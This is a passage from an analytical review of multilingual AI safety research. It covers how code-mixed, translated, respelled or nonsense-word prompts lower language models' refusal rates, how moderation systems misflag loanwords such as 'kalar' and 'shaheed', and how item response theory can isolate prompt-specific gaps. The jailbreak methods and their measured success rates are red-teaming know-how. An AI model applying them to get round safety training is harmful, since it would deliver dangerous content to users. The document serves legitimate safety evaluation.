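Without mixing, the rate for the Bengali set was about 20%. Translating the most toxic word therefore raised it by only about 8 points, and translating two words did not raise it. Translating more than two made little difference. The team reports the same trend for the other models.

At first sight, this is strong evidence that the mixture matters more than the single word. It also seems to contradict the word-form view, on which translating two harm words should weaken refusal more than translating one. When the team translated the second word, the rate instead fell by a further 10 points in Bengali and 12 in Spanish.

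The team then left the most toxic words in English and translated less toxic ones, from the 20th to the 60th percentile of *δ*. Mistral's average rate across the ten languages was 64% to 65%, not far below the 72% for fully mixed questions. Translating five words instead of one barely changed the rate. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the context around the toxic words does more to prevent a harmful answer than the toxic words themselves.

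That conclusion may be right, but it would be surprising if one unremarkable foreign word disrupted the context almost as much as thorough mixing. The request for a mixed answer is a simpler explanation, because every condition except the English baseline included it. Perhaps this request alone raised Mistral's rate to about 65%. Translating a neutral word would then have added almost nothing, while translating a toxic word would have lowered the rate by making the question less harmful. The team would have needed to ask the original English questions with a request for mixed answers to rule this out.

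The label on the comparison condition is also confusing. The team calls it "Case 1", which they define as the prompts that get a safe answer in English and a harmful answer when mixed. Every mixed prompt in that group is a successful attack by definition, so the group's attack success rate would be 100%. The 64% for Bengali must therefore describe the wider set of fully mixed questions with mixed answers, not English questions with their toxic words left in place.

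### Did the translated words keep their meaning?

The replacement experiment isolates the effect of word form only if a translation means the same as the original and the model understands it. The published examples raise doubts about both conditions.

In one question, the team replaced *psychopaths* with Bengali *pagol*, which the model explained in its answer as "mad or insane persons". *Pagol* is broader and milder than *psychopath*, so the new question was less hostile. The synonym swaps within English had a similar weakness. If many translations were milder in this way, the models would have given fewer harmful answers without refusing more often.

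In another question, *fear* became *bhoy*, the Bengali word for fear in Latin letters. The model apparently did not recognise the word and wrote about a "Bhajan (Bhoy) Sabha", a gathering for devotional songs, describing people who used such gatherings to threaten others. The answer was still hostile because the question also contained the English word *intimidation*.

*Fear* was one of the less toxic words, and *psychopaths* one of the most toxic. A question usually remains hostile if the model misunderstands a translated neutral word, but it may lose much of its harm if the model misunderstands the word that carried most of the hostility. Misunderstanding could therefore produce the same pattern as the team's account, with high rates for neutral words and low rates for toxic ones.

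The shared-meaning view can also explain the low rates. A model that understood the Bengali harm word would respond to the question much as it did to the English one, which would explain rates close to 20%. The Spanish results are harder to interpret without Mistral's unmixed rate for the same questions. Their rates of 39% to 51% are well above the overall English average of 9%, so translating one or two words may have had a substantial effect.

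The attack success rate does not show which explanation is right, because it measures only how often a model gives harmful answers. When Mistral's success rate is 18%, the other 82% of its responses may include harmless or off-topic answers as well as refusals.

### Refusals and confused answers

In a small experiment for Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, volunteers gave the multilingual model Tiny Aya Global harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. A simple count of safe and unsafe answers would have rated 96% of the answers safe, but the model refused only 66% of the prompts. About 30% of the answers were "confused", meaning the model replied in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise or wrote something incoherent.

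Confused answers make a model look safer than it is. The volunteers expect that as models get better at understanding mixed text, they will either refuse such prompts or comply with them, but the volunteers can't predict which. Confusion also distorts comparisons between languages. If a model understands English–Spanish mixtures better than English–Bengali ones, it may give more harmful answers to the Spanish mixtures even if its safety training works equally well in both.

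Akinode and colleagues mixed languages in the opposite direction, adding English to prompts in African languages. The models gave fewer off-target answers than to prompts entirely in the African language. Harmful answers became more common with some combinations of model and language, but stayed the same or became less common with others. The English words seem to have helped the models understand the request, and whether a model then refused depended on its safety training.

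The effect of mixing probably depends on the prompt's original language. Adding Bengali to an English prompt can make it harder for a model to understand, while adding English to a Yoruba prompt can make it easier. A single figure for "code-mixed prompts" would combine these opposite effects.

### Mixed speech

The clearest attempt to separate misunderstanding from a failure to refuse used spoken requests. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine audio models on 100 harmful requests and 100 matching harmless ones. They translated the English requests into German, Spanish, French and Italian, produced mixed versions for all ten pairs of the five languages, and converted everything to synthetic speech. A native or near-native speaker of all five languages checked the texts and recordings.

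Each mixed request had roughly half its words in each language. When one of the languages was English, the other supplied the grammar, so the English–German requests were German sentences with many English words. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers to harmful requests into refusals, off-target answers and harmful answers. These are the averages across the nine models:

| | One language | English and another language | Two languages other than English |
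|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests** | | | |
| Refused | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| Off-target answer | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Harmful answer | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |
| **Harmless requests** | | | |
| Refused | 24.6% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| Off-target answer | 4.6% | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| Carried out | 70.9% | 67.6% | 55.7% |

Mixing English with another language raised the rate of harmful answers by only 0.6 percentage points. Three of the nine models gave fewer harmful answers to these mixtures than to requests in one language. Banerjee and colleagues found an increase of 60 points.

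The two studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why their results are so far apart. The speech study used five European languages that models handle well, and its requests were for things like malware and fraud schemes, which may be easier to recognise as harmful than a prejudiced question. It also included large commercial models. Still, its result is evidence against the idea that mixing English with another language always drastically affects refusal.

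Mixing two languages other than English had a larger effect. It lowered refusals by about 12 points compared with requests in one language, a statistically significant drop across the models. However, about three-fifths of the lost refusals became off-target answers, and the rate of harmful answers rose by only 4.5 points.

Even those 4.5 points are not all due to mixing, because the baseline includes English and the mixtures do not. The models typically gave their fewest harmful answers in English, so the average for the other four languages must be higher than 16.4%. It can't be higher than 20.5%, which would require a rate of zero in English:

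5 × 16.39% / 4 = 20.5%

Mixing two of these languages raised the rate of harmful answers by between 0.4 and 4.5 points compared with using one alone.

### Can misunderstanding produce a harmful answer?

Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that the extra harmful answers come from failures of safety training, not of comprehension. The models did understand less when the languages were mixed, since they carried out fewer harmless requests. But a model that doesn't understand a harmful request should give an irrelevant answer, which would reduce the number of harmful answers rather than increase it.

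This argument works well against the idea that models completely misunderstand mixed-language prompts. Voxtral, an open audio model, carried out 68.5% of the harmless requests that mixed two non-English languages and gave harmful answers to 49.8% of the matching harmful ones. It clearly understood many of the harmful requests and still answered them. But it was nearly as unsafe with a single language, at 46.8%, so mixing was not its main problem.

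The argument is weaker when a model misunderstands only part of a request. The model may grasp the topic but miss the one word that makes the request harmful. It would then give a relevant answer without seeing a reason to refuse, and the judge would count that answer as harmful if it was useful for the harmful purpose. The Bengali answer about devotional gatherings shows that a model can misread a word and still write something hostile. This kind of error matters most for borrowed words, since a model that read *salvage* as "rescue" could understand everything else in the sentence.

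The distinction between off-target and harmful answers is also the least reliable part of the results. Two people checked 180 of GPT-4.1's labels. The labels matched their judgments in 85% of cases overall but in only 76.7% for mixtures without English, and most mismatches were about whether an answer was harmful or off target. GPT-4.1 almost never confused refusals with harmful answers. The drop in refusals is therefore well established, but how much of it led to harmful answers is less certain.

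Models refused 79.3% of harmful requests when the mixture included English, compared with 69.8% when it didn't. They were no more likely to refuse the test's harmless requests, which resemble the harmful ones, when the mixture included English. Better comprehension fits both results, because it would help a model recognise harmful requests without making it refuse harmless ones. The word-form view could explain the first result if English harm words triggered the extra refusals, but it doesn't fit the second.

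The study also provides some evidence that English words inside German sentences, such as *Shooting*, don't often cause false alarms. On average, the refusal rate for harmless mixtures with English differed by only 0.2 points from the rate for harmless requests in a single language. Individual models changed much more, in both directions. Gemma 3n refused 39.4% of the harmless requests in one language and 49.0% of the mixtures with English, while Audio Flamingo 3 went from 35.0% to 25.8%. The study provides little evidence about written spellings, since most of the models processed the sound directly.

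### Invented words and unusual spellings

Ceccatelli and colleagues also added invented words to the requests while keeping all the original ones. The invented words sounded plausible in the language of the request but meant nothing. As the team added more, refusals of harmful requests fell from 76.2% to 63.4%, averaged over all language conditions. Harmful answers rose from 18.4% to 24.6%, and off-target answers from 5.4% to 11.9%.

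This effect doesn't require a second language. When single-language requests contained the most invented words, models gave harmful answers to 23.6% of them, compared with 20.9% of unaltered mixtures of two non-English languages. So unfamiliar words near an unchanged harm word can weaken refusal. This supports the idea that the surrounding text matters, although the invented words also made the requests harder to understand.

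The team then checked how the models interpreted the invented words. With the fewest insertions, models replaced them with real words in 56.7% of cases on average, and GPT-4o did so in 96.8%. The models seldom gave the invented words a harmful meaning. A model might likewise replace a rare borrowing with a familiar word and lose the local meaning without showing any confusion. Unlike invented words, though, real borrowings are in use, so a model has at least some chance of having learned them.

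Unusual spelling can have a similar effect. *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs* (2025) finds that safety can fail on informal, sound-based spellings in mixed text even when the model understands the request, and traces the weakness to the tokenizer. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) cites work on Arabic in Latin letters as part of the evidence that a change of script can weaken both toxicity detectors and refusals.

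These results give the word-form view some support, because a respelled word keeps its meaning for a human reader. But they concern spellings that a model has seldom seen in its safety training, while *salvage* and *Shooting* have ordinary English spellings. The failure of a respelled harm word to cause a refusal does not show that a familiar spelling will cause one regardless of the word's local meaning.

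### Translating mixed prompts into English

If mixing is the problem, translating the prompt back into English should help. Banerjee and colleagues recovered roughly 80% of the lost safety with a translation-based method, which suggests that the models' ability to refuse was largely intact and that the mixing kept it from working.

Ceccatelli and colleagues similarly instructed the audio models to reconstruct unclear requests in English and check their intention before answering. Qwen3-Omni's rate of harmful answers fell from 8.6% to 3.3%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from about 19% to 62.1%. GPT-4o's refusals of harmless requests rose from about 11% to 89.3%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose by less than 2 points. Much of the apparent gain in safety came from the models refusing far more requests overall, including harmless ones.

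Translating borrowed words could introduce the error, for instance by copying *salvage* unchanged into English. A careless translation could also render German *Shooting*, which means a photo shoot, as a gunfight. Neither study tested words of this kind, so the recovery of 80% is weak evidence about them.

### Why mixing does not test a shift in meaning

A shifted loanword keeps its form but changes its meaning. The mixing experiments, like the synonym swaps within English, change the form and keep the meaning. Even the replacement experiment, which sometimes changes only one word, puts a Bengali word with its ordinary Bengali meaning into an English sentence. *Pagol*, for example, has no English meaning that could mislead the model.

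The mixed prompts probably contain many established loanwords. Speakers of Hindi and Bengali use English words such as *tourism* and *hygiene* every day, and both occur in the published examples. But these words mean much the same in both languages. The team also did not record which English words were loanwords and which were one-off switches into English, so the results cannot show whether models treat the two differently.

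Mixing also makes the effect of a borrowed word harder to measure. Many Filipinos combine Tagalog and English in everyday writing, so a natural prompt with *salvage* may well be mixed. If a model answers a harmful prompt of this kind, it may have misread *salvage*, or the mixture may have made it less likely to refuse. The effect of mixing ranged from under 1 to 60 percentage points in these studies, so researchers cannot subtract a standard amount to correct for it. They would have to compare the prompt with an equally mixed one that replaces *salvage* with an unambiguous word for killing.

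## Do moderation systems flag harmless borrowed words and miss harmful local ones?

Social media companies screen huge numbers of posts that use borrowed words in their everyday local sense. The simplest screening tool is a list of forbidden words. The list applies regardless of context, so it is fairly easy to trace how a wrong meaning gets into it.

### Word lists translated from another language

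Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, used lists of this kind to find offensive language that a translation system had added to its output. The lists cover 200 languages, and translators made most of them from an initial English list of profanities, insults, hate terms and sexual terms. The detector flags a sentence that contains any entry as a separate word, so *assistant* does not match the English entry *ass*.

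The team machine-translated about 473,000 English sentences into 164 languages. For eight output languages, native speakers then checked every flagged sentence to see whether the listed word was offensive in context. The detector flagged nothing in Traditional Chinese. These are the results for the other seven:

| Output language | Flagged sentences | Harmless in context | Share of flags that were wrong |
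|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 49 | 29 | 59.2% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 35.8% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 5.9% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 0.9% |
| French | 898 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 0% |
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 0% |

Costa-jussà and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the last column, which gives the share of flags that were wrong. The term usually means the share of all harmless sentences that a system flags, and that share is tiny here. In Chinese, for example, the detector wrongly flagged only 29 of some 473,000 sentences. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how much real abuse the text contains. In a set of more formal sentences, the detector flagged only 37 across the eight languages, and 32 of those flags were wrong, including all nine in Persian.

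A translated list can match harmless words for several reasons. The English word *prick*, for example, is listed as an insult but can also mean a jab from a needle. A translator who sees it without context may choose a word for the jab. Even a good translation of the insult may have harmless senses that nobody considered when compiling the English list. If speakers have borrowed the English word, the translator may leave it unchanged, and the loanword is then flagged as if it were equally offensive. The list stores only spellings, so it also matches every harmless use of these words.

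The opposite error, missing a harmful local word, is easier to overlook. A word that is offensive only in the local language would not be on an English list, so someone translating that list into Filipino would have no reason to add *salvage*.

Costa-jussà and colleagues warn about homographs (different words with the same spelling), words with several senses, translation errors and lists centred on English. They do not say which of these caused the errors in Chinese and Persian, so the figures are not evidence about loanwords specifically. They also checked up to 300 unflagged sentences per language and found that the detector had missed at most 2.9%. But they counted a miss only if the sentence contained another form of a word already on the list, such as a missing plural, so a list with no local slurs could still have no misses.

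One example from the study does involve a lookalike word. The larger of two translation models unusually often turned *doff*, one of the nonsense words in the English sentences, into something offensive. The team suspects the model connected it with *dof*, South African slang for "stupid". The smaller model did not make this error, so it may have required more knowledge of slang.

### *Kalar* in Myanmar

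In May 2017, dozens of Facebook users in Myanmar reported that the site had temporarily barred them for posting the word *kalar*, a common insult for Muslims. According to Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*, some said the site had barred them for other words containing the same sound.

The Burmese word *kalar* appears in stone inscriptions from the 1100s, and a well-known 17th-century historian was called U Kala. Burmese speakers once used the word for foreigners from the west, including Europeans, whom they called "white *kalar*". By the late 19th century it usually meant a person from India, and resentment during British rule gave it a hostile tone. Its origin is uncertain. The Myanmar Language Commission derives it from Pali *kula*, "noble" or "noble race", while a popular explanation, with no scholarly support, breaks it into Burmese words for crossing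 over the sea.

*Kalar* also appears in ordinary compounds. The Burmese word for a chair is literally "*kalar* seat", and a chickpea is a "*kalar* bean". Users began to test Facebook with such words. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) reproduces a removed post by a user who wanted to sit on a chair, eat split-pea curry and watch an Indian film.

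Facebook had intended a narrower rule. Writing for the company in *Hard Questions*, Allan (2017) says its policy was to remove *kalar* when someone used it to attack a person or group, and to leave harmless uses alone. He admits that Facebook had recently had trouble enforcing this, mainly because the context was hard to understand. He says the company then got it right but expected the problem to last.

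If the Pali derivation is correct, *kalar*, like *salvage*, was harmless in the donor language and became harmful in the recipient language. A system that read it in the donor sense would miss insults. Facebook made the opposite mistake by applying a rule about the local insult to other local uses of the same letters. The Pali meaning played no part. Adding a harmful local word to a list can therefore replace missed insults with false alarms.

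The case is weaker evidence about automatic classifiers, because either software or hurried reviewers could have made the same errors. Global Voices describes the removals as automated, but Allan writes mostly about users who report posts and staff who review them.

### *Shaheed* and the English word "martyr"

*Shaheed* is an Arabic word connected with bearing witness. Speakers of many other languages have borrowed it, often with a new spelling. They use it for people who die in war, accidents or disasters, or while performing a religious duty, and as a first name or surname. Extremists also use it to honour people who died carrying out attacks.

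Meta, Facebook's parent company, keeps a list of "dangerous" people and organisations that users may not praise. It presumed that *shaheed* meant "martyr", so it treated any use of the word for a listed person as praise. Its usual exceptions for news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply. Meta told the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

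The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, gives examples of posts that Meta would remove under the rule. One is a complaint about the condition of a road named after a listed person, if the name included *shaheed*. Another is a human rights defender's report that a state had executed a listed person without trial. The rule did not forbid using the word for anyone else, but the Board thought it led to mistaken removals of those uses too, because it discouraged attention to context.

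To see how people used the word, the Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts after the Hamas-led attacks of October 2023 and the start of Israel's military action in Gaza. Only two posts supported Hamas. Nearly all used the word to describe Palestinian casualties and mentioned no listed person or organisation. This is good evidence of the word's ordinary meaning, but it does not show how often Meta's rule was wrong, because the review could include only posts that were still online, and most of those were about people the rule did not cover.

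The Board recommended that Meta stop treating the word alone as a violation. It said Meta should remove a post that calls a listed person *shaheed* only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention or call to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. Even then, news reports and neutral discussion should stay up. A minority of the Board disagreed. Some wanted to keep the ban because terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others thought there was too little data on either the harm or the mistaken removals to justify a looser rule.

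Meta tested the proposal on real posts. It found that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, and in July 2024 it agreed to adopt the new rule in full, according to its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*. After the change, the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views, according to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse*. This suggests the old rule had suppressed widely read posts, but the number of such posts also depends on the news, and the increase does not show how many were harmless.

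Meta's policy staff chose one English translation of *shaheed* and applied it to every language that uses the word, including those in which its meaning had developed further. The narrow meaning therefore came from English, which was neither the donor nor the recipient language. *Shaheed* is a loanword in many of the affected languages, but borrowing did not cause the error, since Arabic speakers had the same problem with their native word.

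A policy of this kind can also affect automatic systems, because Meta uses its reviewers' decisions to train and refine its classifiers. It also reassesses many of them for accuracy after each human review. While the ban was in force, a reviewer who followed the rules would have labelled a neutral news report as a violation. A classifier could learn that error from the label, and a check against reviewers' decisions would then count it as correct. To an outsider, the classifier would seem to react to the word's form, although it had learned what the policy required. Nobody outside the company can measure how often this happened, because Meta has declined to publish its classifiers' accuracy by language.

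### Five systems in eleven languages

Outside researchers can test open systems more thoroughly. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) compared five of them in English, Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They argue that such systems judge a message by its wording instead of by what it does. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which develops software for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. They disclose this and tested none of the company's products.

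The first system was HurtLex, a word list built largely by translating an Italian source. The second was a toxicity classifier. The other three were guard models: two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard, with 7 billion.

The test sentences came from two public collections, HateCheck for English and Multilingual HateCheck for the other languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked them. One group contained harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, for example because they mention a minority, quote an insult in order to object to it, or swear without attacking anyone. The other contained implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, swearing or open insults. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmless sentences that the system flagged and the second is the percentage of implicit hate that it missed:

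| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 51.8 / 42.1 | 41.3 / 15.0 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 / 54.3 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 40.0 / 27.9 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| German | 30.6 / 83.4 | 51.8 / 40.0 | 49.9 / 33.1 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Arabic | 4.3 / 100 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
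| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0 / 100 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 22.7 / 72.1 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The Hindi results show why we need to measure flag rates on both harmless and hateful sentences. The word list flagged no harmless Hindi sentences, but it also flagged no hateful ones, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, and the test sentences are in Latin letters. The larger Qwen3Guard barely distinguished between the two kinds of sentence. It flagged 19.9% of the harmless Hindi sentences, the lowest rate for any language, and only 22.9% of the hateful ones.

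PolyGuard missed 40% of implicit hate in Hindi and only 0.7% in English. The English figure is less impressive than it seems, because PolyGuard also flagged 60.7% of the harmless English sentences. One way to combine the two errors is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences that a system flags and the share of harmless ones that it lets through:

balanced accuracy = ((100% − missed) + (100% − wrongly flagged)) / 2

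For PolyGuard this gives about 69% in English, 58% in Arabic and 52% in Hindi, where guessing would give 50%.

### The comparison with native speakers

Sabadin and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, so that a badly placed threshold would not count against it. They compared this score with the balanced accuracy of the individual native speakers who had originally labelled the same sentences. The comparison favours the systems, because the AUC credits the whole ranking while a person is judged on one yes-or-no answer per sentence.

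Even so, 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language scored reliably lower than the native speakers. The word list and the toxicity classifier were close to chance in most languages. PolyGuard scored highest, with 0.87 in English, but the English annotators scored 0.99. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful. Those sentences were evidently open to dispute, so matching the French annotators is weak evidence of a system's accuracy.

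Larger models did better in most languages but little or no better in the two weakest, Arabic and Hindi. The average AUC across nine languages rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. PolyGuard had the same scores as the larger Qwen3Guard in both. The native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the sentences were clear enough to people who knew the language.

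These results probably understate how well the guard models do their normal work. Their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, but Sabadin and colleagues used them to find hate speech in single sentences. PolyGuard received each sentence as a user's request with an empty reply. A guard model might reasonably flag a quoted insult that a hate-speech moderator would allow. This difference in task could account for many of the false alarms, but it does not explain why the same model separated the two groups so much better in German than in Arabic.

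The implicit hate examples in each language also come from only about 20 sentence templates, so small differences between languages are unreliable. PolyGuard's 39-point gap between Hindi and English is still far larger than chance would produce.

### Does "lexical" mean the same as "reacting to word forms"?

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still decide "largely on form". They contrast form with function, meaning what a message does, so their conclusion is different from the word-form view. A sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it has the same topic as the insult but a different function. A model could understand every word of that sentence and still flag it because it mentions hatred of a minority.

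PolyGuard flagged between 57% and 69% of the harmless sentences in each of the eleven languages, including those written in Chinese and Arabic script. English spellings cannot explain such a uniform rate. Either PolyGuard learned separate trigger words in each language, or it detects the same topics in all of them and flags those topics too readily. The second explanation fits the view that safety behaviour follows meaning shared across languages, though that meaning would be only the broad topic of a sentence.

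The word list is the only system that certainly reacts to word forms, so the other systems can be compared with it. Across languages, the more harmless sentences it flagged, the less hate it missed (rank correlation −0.91). Which error was more common in a language depended on how many usable entries the list had for it. The list caught hate largely because of words such as *gay* and *black*, which also caused its false alarms. The small Qwen3Guard showed no clear relationship between the two errors (−0.23), so its errors do not follow the pattern of a word list. The toxicity classifier had a correlation of −0.73, but this was because it gave harmless sentences much higher scores in some languages than in others while its threshold stayed the same. The correlation alone therefore cannot show that a system reacts to word forms.

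Among the languages other than Hindi, PolyGuard raised the most false alarms and missed the most hate in Arabic. Something similar seems to have happened in Myanmar. Facebook was removing posts about chairs while, according to an independent assessment that Sabadin and colleagues cite, it was not doing enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. Flagging a few words does little to protect people from hostile posts that don't contain them.

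None of this measures shifted loanwords directly. Implicit hate contains no slurs, so missing it is different from missing a local slur. The harmless English sentences come closest, because only the English collection includes harmless homonyms of slurs. Allan gives the example of *fag*, an ordinary British term for a cigarette. The other ten languages, in which it would be useful to test words like *Shooting*, have nothing equivalent.

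### Borrowed words that became slurs

Some slurs are borrowed words with a shifted meaning. Bengali *malaun*, an insult for Hindus, comes from Arabic *mal'un*, "accursed", which Malay and Indonesian speakers also borrowed. A system that relied on the Arabic sense might classify *malaun* as unpleasant but not as an attack on people for their religion. The difference matters under rules like Facebook's, which in 2017 defined hate speech as a direct attack on people because of characteristics such as race or religious affiliation.

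*Keling*, a word for people of South Indian origin in Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, comes from the name of the Kalinga kingdom in India. It used to be neutral, and older books use it without hostility, but many people have considered it a slur since the middle of the 20th century. A model trained on a lot of historical text could therefore learn an outdated local meaning, even if it never confuses the word with anything in another language.

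Such changes can also happen quickly. Ukrainians have long called Russians *moskal*, "Muscovite", and Russians have called Ukrainians *khokhol*, "topknot". After the conflict began in 2014, people on each side started reporting the other side's word as hate speech. Allan says that Facebook agreed with both sides and began removing both words. A classifier trained on posts from before the conflict would have learned from many uses of these words that nobody had thought worth reporting.

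### What local training data can and cannot show

If systems miss *malaun* or *salvage* because their training data has too few examples, adding local data should help, but many recent guard models have little of it. Qwen3Guard's developers report coverage of 119 languages and PolyGuard's report 17, but Sabadin and colleagues report that such models' multilingual data relies substantially on machine translation of English safety data. As with the translated word lists, that data therefore probably lacks such local words.

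Including a language in training does not seem to be enough. PolyGuard was trained on both Arabic and Hindi, yet it could barely separate hateful from harmless sentences in either. For Hindi, the script may be part of the reason, if most of the training text was in Devanagari. Script does not explain the Arabic result, because the test used Arabic's normal script. Arabic is also not a low-resource language by the standards of Sabadin and colleagues, so thin coverage in general is a poor explanation too. The training data may have lacked text written by Arabic speakers themselves, with the expressions they use to demean people.

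The toxicity classifier was trained on eight of the eleven test languages, but not on Dutch, Polish or Portuguese, which allows a rough comparison. Its AUC averages about 0.57 in the eight training languages and 0.61 in the other three, so training in a language brought no visible advantage. This is only weak evidence that the classifier learned something it could apply across languages, because there are few languages and the scores are close to chance. Its best score, 0.64, was on Hindi in Latin letters, where all three guard models did worst, so the difficulty with romanised Hindi evidently depends on the system.

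The choice of annotators also matters. Sabadin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sap and colleagues on African American English, a dialect often labelled as offensive in toxicity datasets. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Someone who knows only the English sense of *shit* might likewise label a German article about a *Shitstorm* as vulgar. Training a classifier on more German text labelled this way would then reinforce the English judgement.

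Projects with native annotators avoid that error. AfriHate collected hate speech and abuse in fifteen African languages and had native speakers familiar with the local culture label it. Performance still depended heavily on the language. In SEAHateCheck, a similar test for Southeast Asia, accuracy was lowest in Tagalog. This is a bad sign for words like *salvage*, although the test covered hate speech, not killing.

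An improvement after local training would not by itself favour either view. Suppose developers add posts containing *malaun* to the training data and the system begins to catch the insult. It may have learned what the word means to Bengali speakers, which would fit the shared-meaning view, or just another string of letters to flag. Harmless uses would help distinguish the two, because a system that had learned only the string would also flag a newspaper article about the insult or a post by a Hindu who objected to it. Template-based safety training similarly made Olmo refuse more harmless prompts.

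Earlier results for English suggest that a system can learn to accept an alarming word if it has seen enough harmless uses of it. When Röttger and colleagues tested four hate-speech detectors with HateCheck in 2021, all four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. But they correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves with pride or affection. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, in which friendly swearing is common and reclaimed slurs are rare, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, a moderation system for Burmese would need training on many posts about *kalar* seats and *kalar* beans as well as examples of the insult.

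## How much of the safety gap between languages belongs to particular prompts?

A model might comply with a request in Filipino for help to *salvage* a witness because it refuses too rarely in every language, because it refuses less in Filipino than in English, or because it misreads this particular request. An attack success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. If shifted loanwords matter, some prompts should be unusually unsafe in one language even after researchers account for the model's overall safety and the general difficulty of the language.

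In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. (This is not the team behind *Which Words a Model Fears*.) They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that relates a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty to the chance of a correct answer. Here the test-takers are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a correct answer is a safe response.

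### The equation

The team's equation gives the probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L*:

P(safe) = *σ*( *α*(*i*) × [ *θ*(*j*) + *δ*(*j*, *L*) − *β*(*i*) − *γ*(*L*) − *τ*(*i*, *L*) ] )

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ*(*j*) | how safe model *j* is in English |
| *δ*(*j*, *L*) | how much safer (or, if negative, less safe) model *j* is in language *L* than in English |
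| *β*(*i*) | how hard it is to respond safely to prompt *i* in English |
| *γ*(*L*) | how much harder language *L* makes prompts in general |
| *τ*(*i*, *L*) | how much harder prompt *i* is in language *L* than all the other terms predict |
| *α*(*i*) | how sharply prompt *i* separates safer models from less safe ones |
| *σ* | the logistic function, *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), which turns any number into a probability |

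In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero. The important term for borrowed words is *τ*. Exam researchers call the same thing differential item functioning. For example, a maths question about baseball might be harder for pupils in countries where nobody plays it, even if they are just as good at maths.

The data alone cannot separate *γ* from *τ*, because making a whole language one unit harder has the same effect as making each of its prompts one unit harder. The team therefore picked 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave similarly in every language and held their *τ* close to zero. For the other 275 prompts, they assumed that *τ* was near zero unless the data gave good reason to think otherwise.

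### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two English prompts ask for help with a killing. Both have *β* = 0.3 and *α* = 2, and the model has *θ* = 1.5. In English, the chance of a safe response to either is *σ*(2 × [1.5 − 0.3]) = *σ*(2.4), or about 92%.

In Filipino, let *δ* be −0.2 and *γ* be 0.2. The first translation uses an unambiguous word for killing, so *τ* is 0:

*σ*(2 × [1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0]) = *σ*(1.6) ≈ 83%

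The second translation uses *salvage*, which the model tends to misread, so *τ* is 1.5:

*σ*(2 × [1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 1.5]) = *σ*(−1.4) ≈ 20%

The two Filipino prompts differ only in *τ*, but the chance of a safe response is 63 percentage points lower for one than for the other. In a test of 100 otherwise similar prompts, a drop of that size on one prompt would lower the average by only about 0.6 points.

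### The test

Zhang, Patel and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with translations into Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, mostly smaller and cheaper ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran nearly all the models with four settings for how random the answers are, which made 61 configurations.

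Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, giving about 1.9 million responses in total. The same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, and this happened more often in low-resource languages. With only one answer per prompt, this random variation could easily look like a prompt-specific gap.

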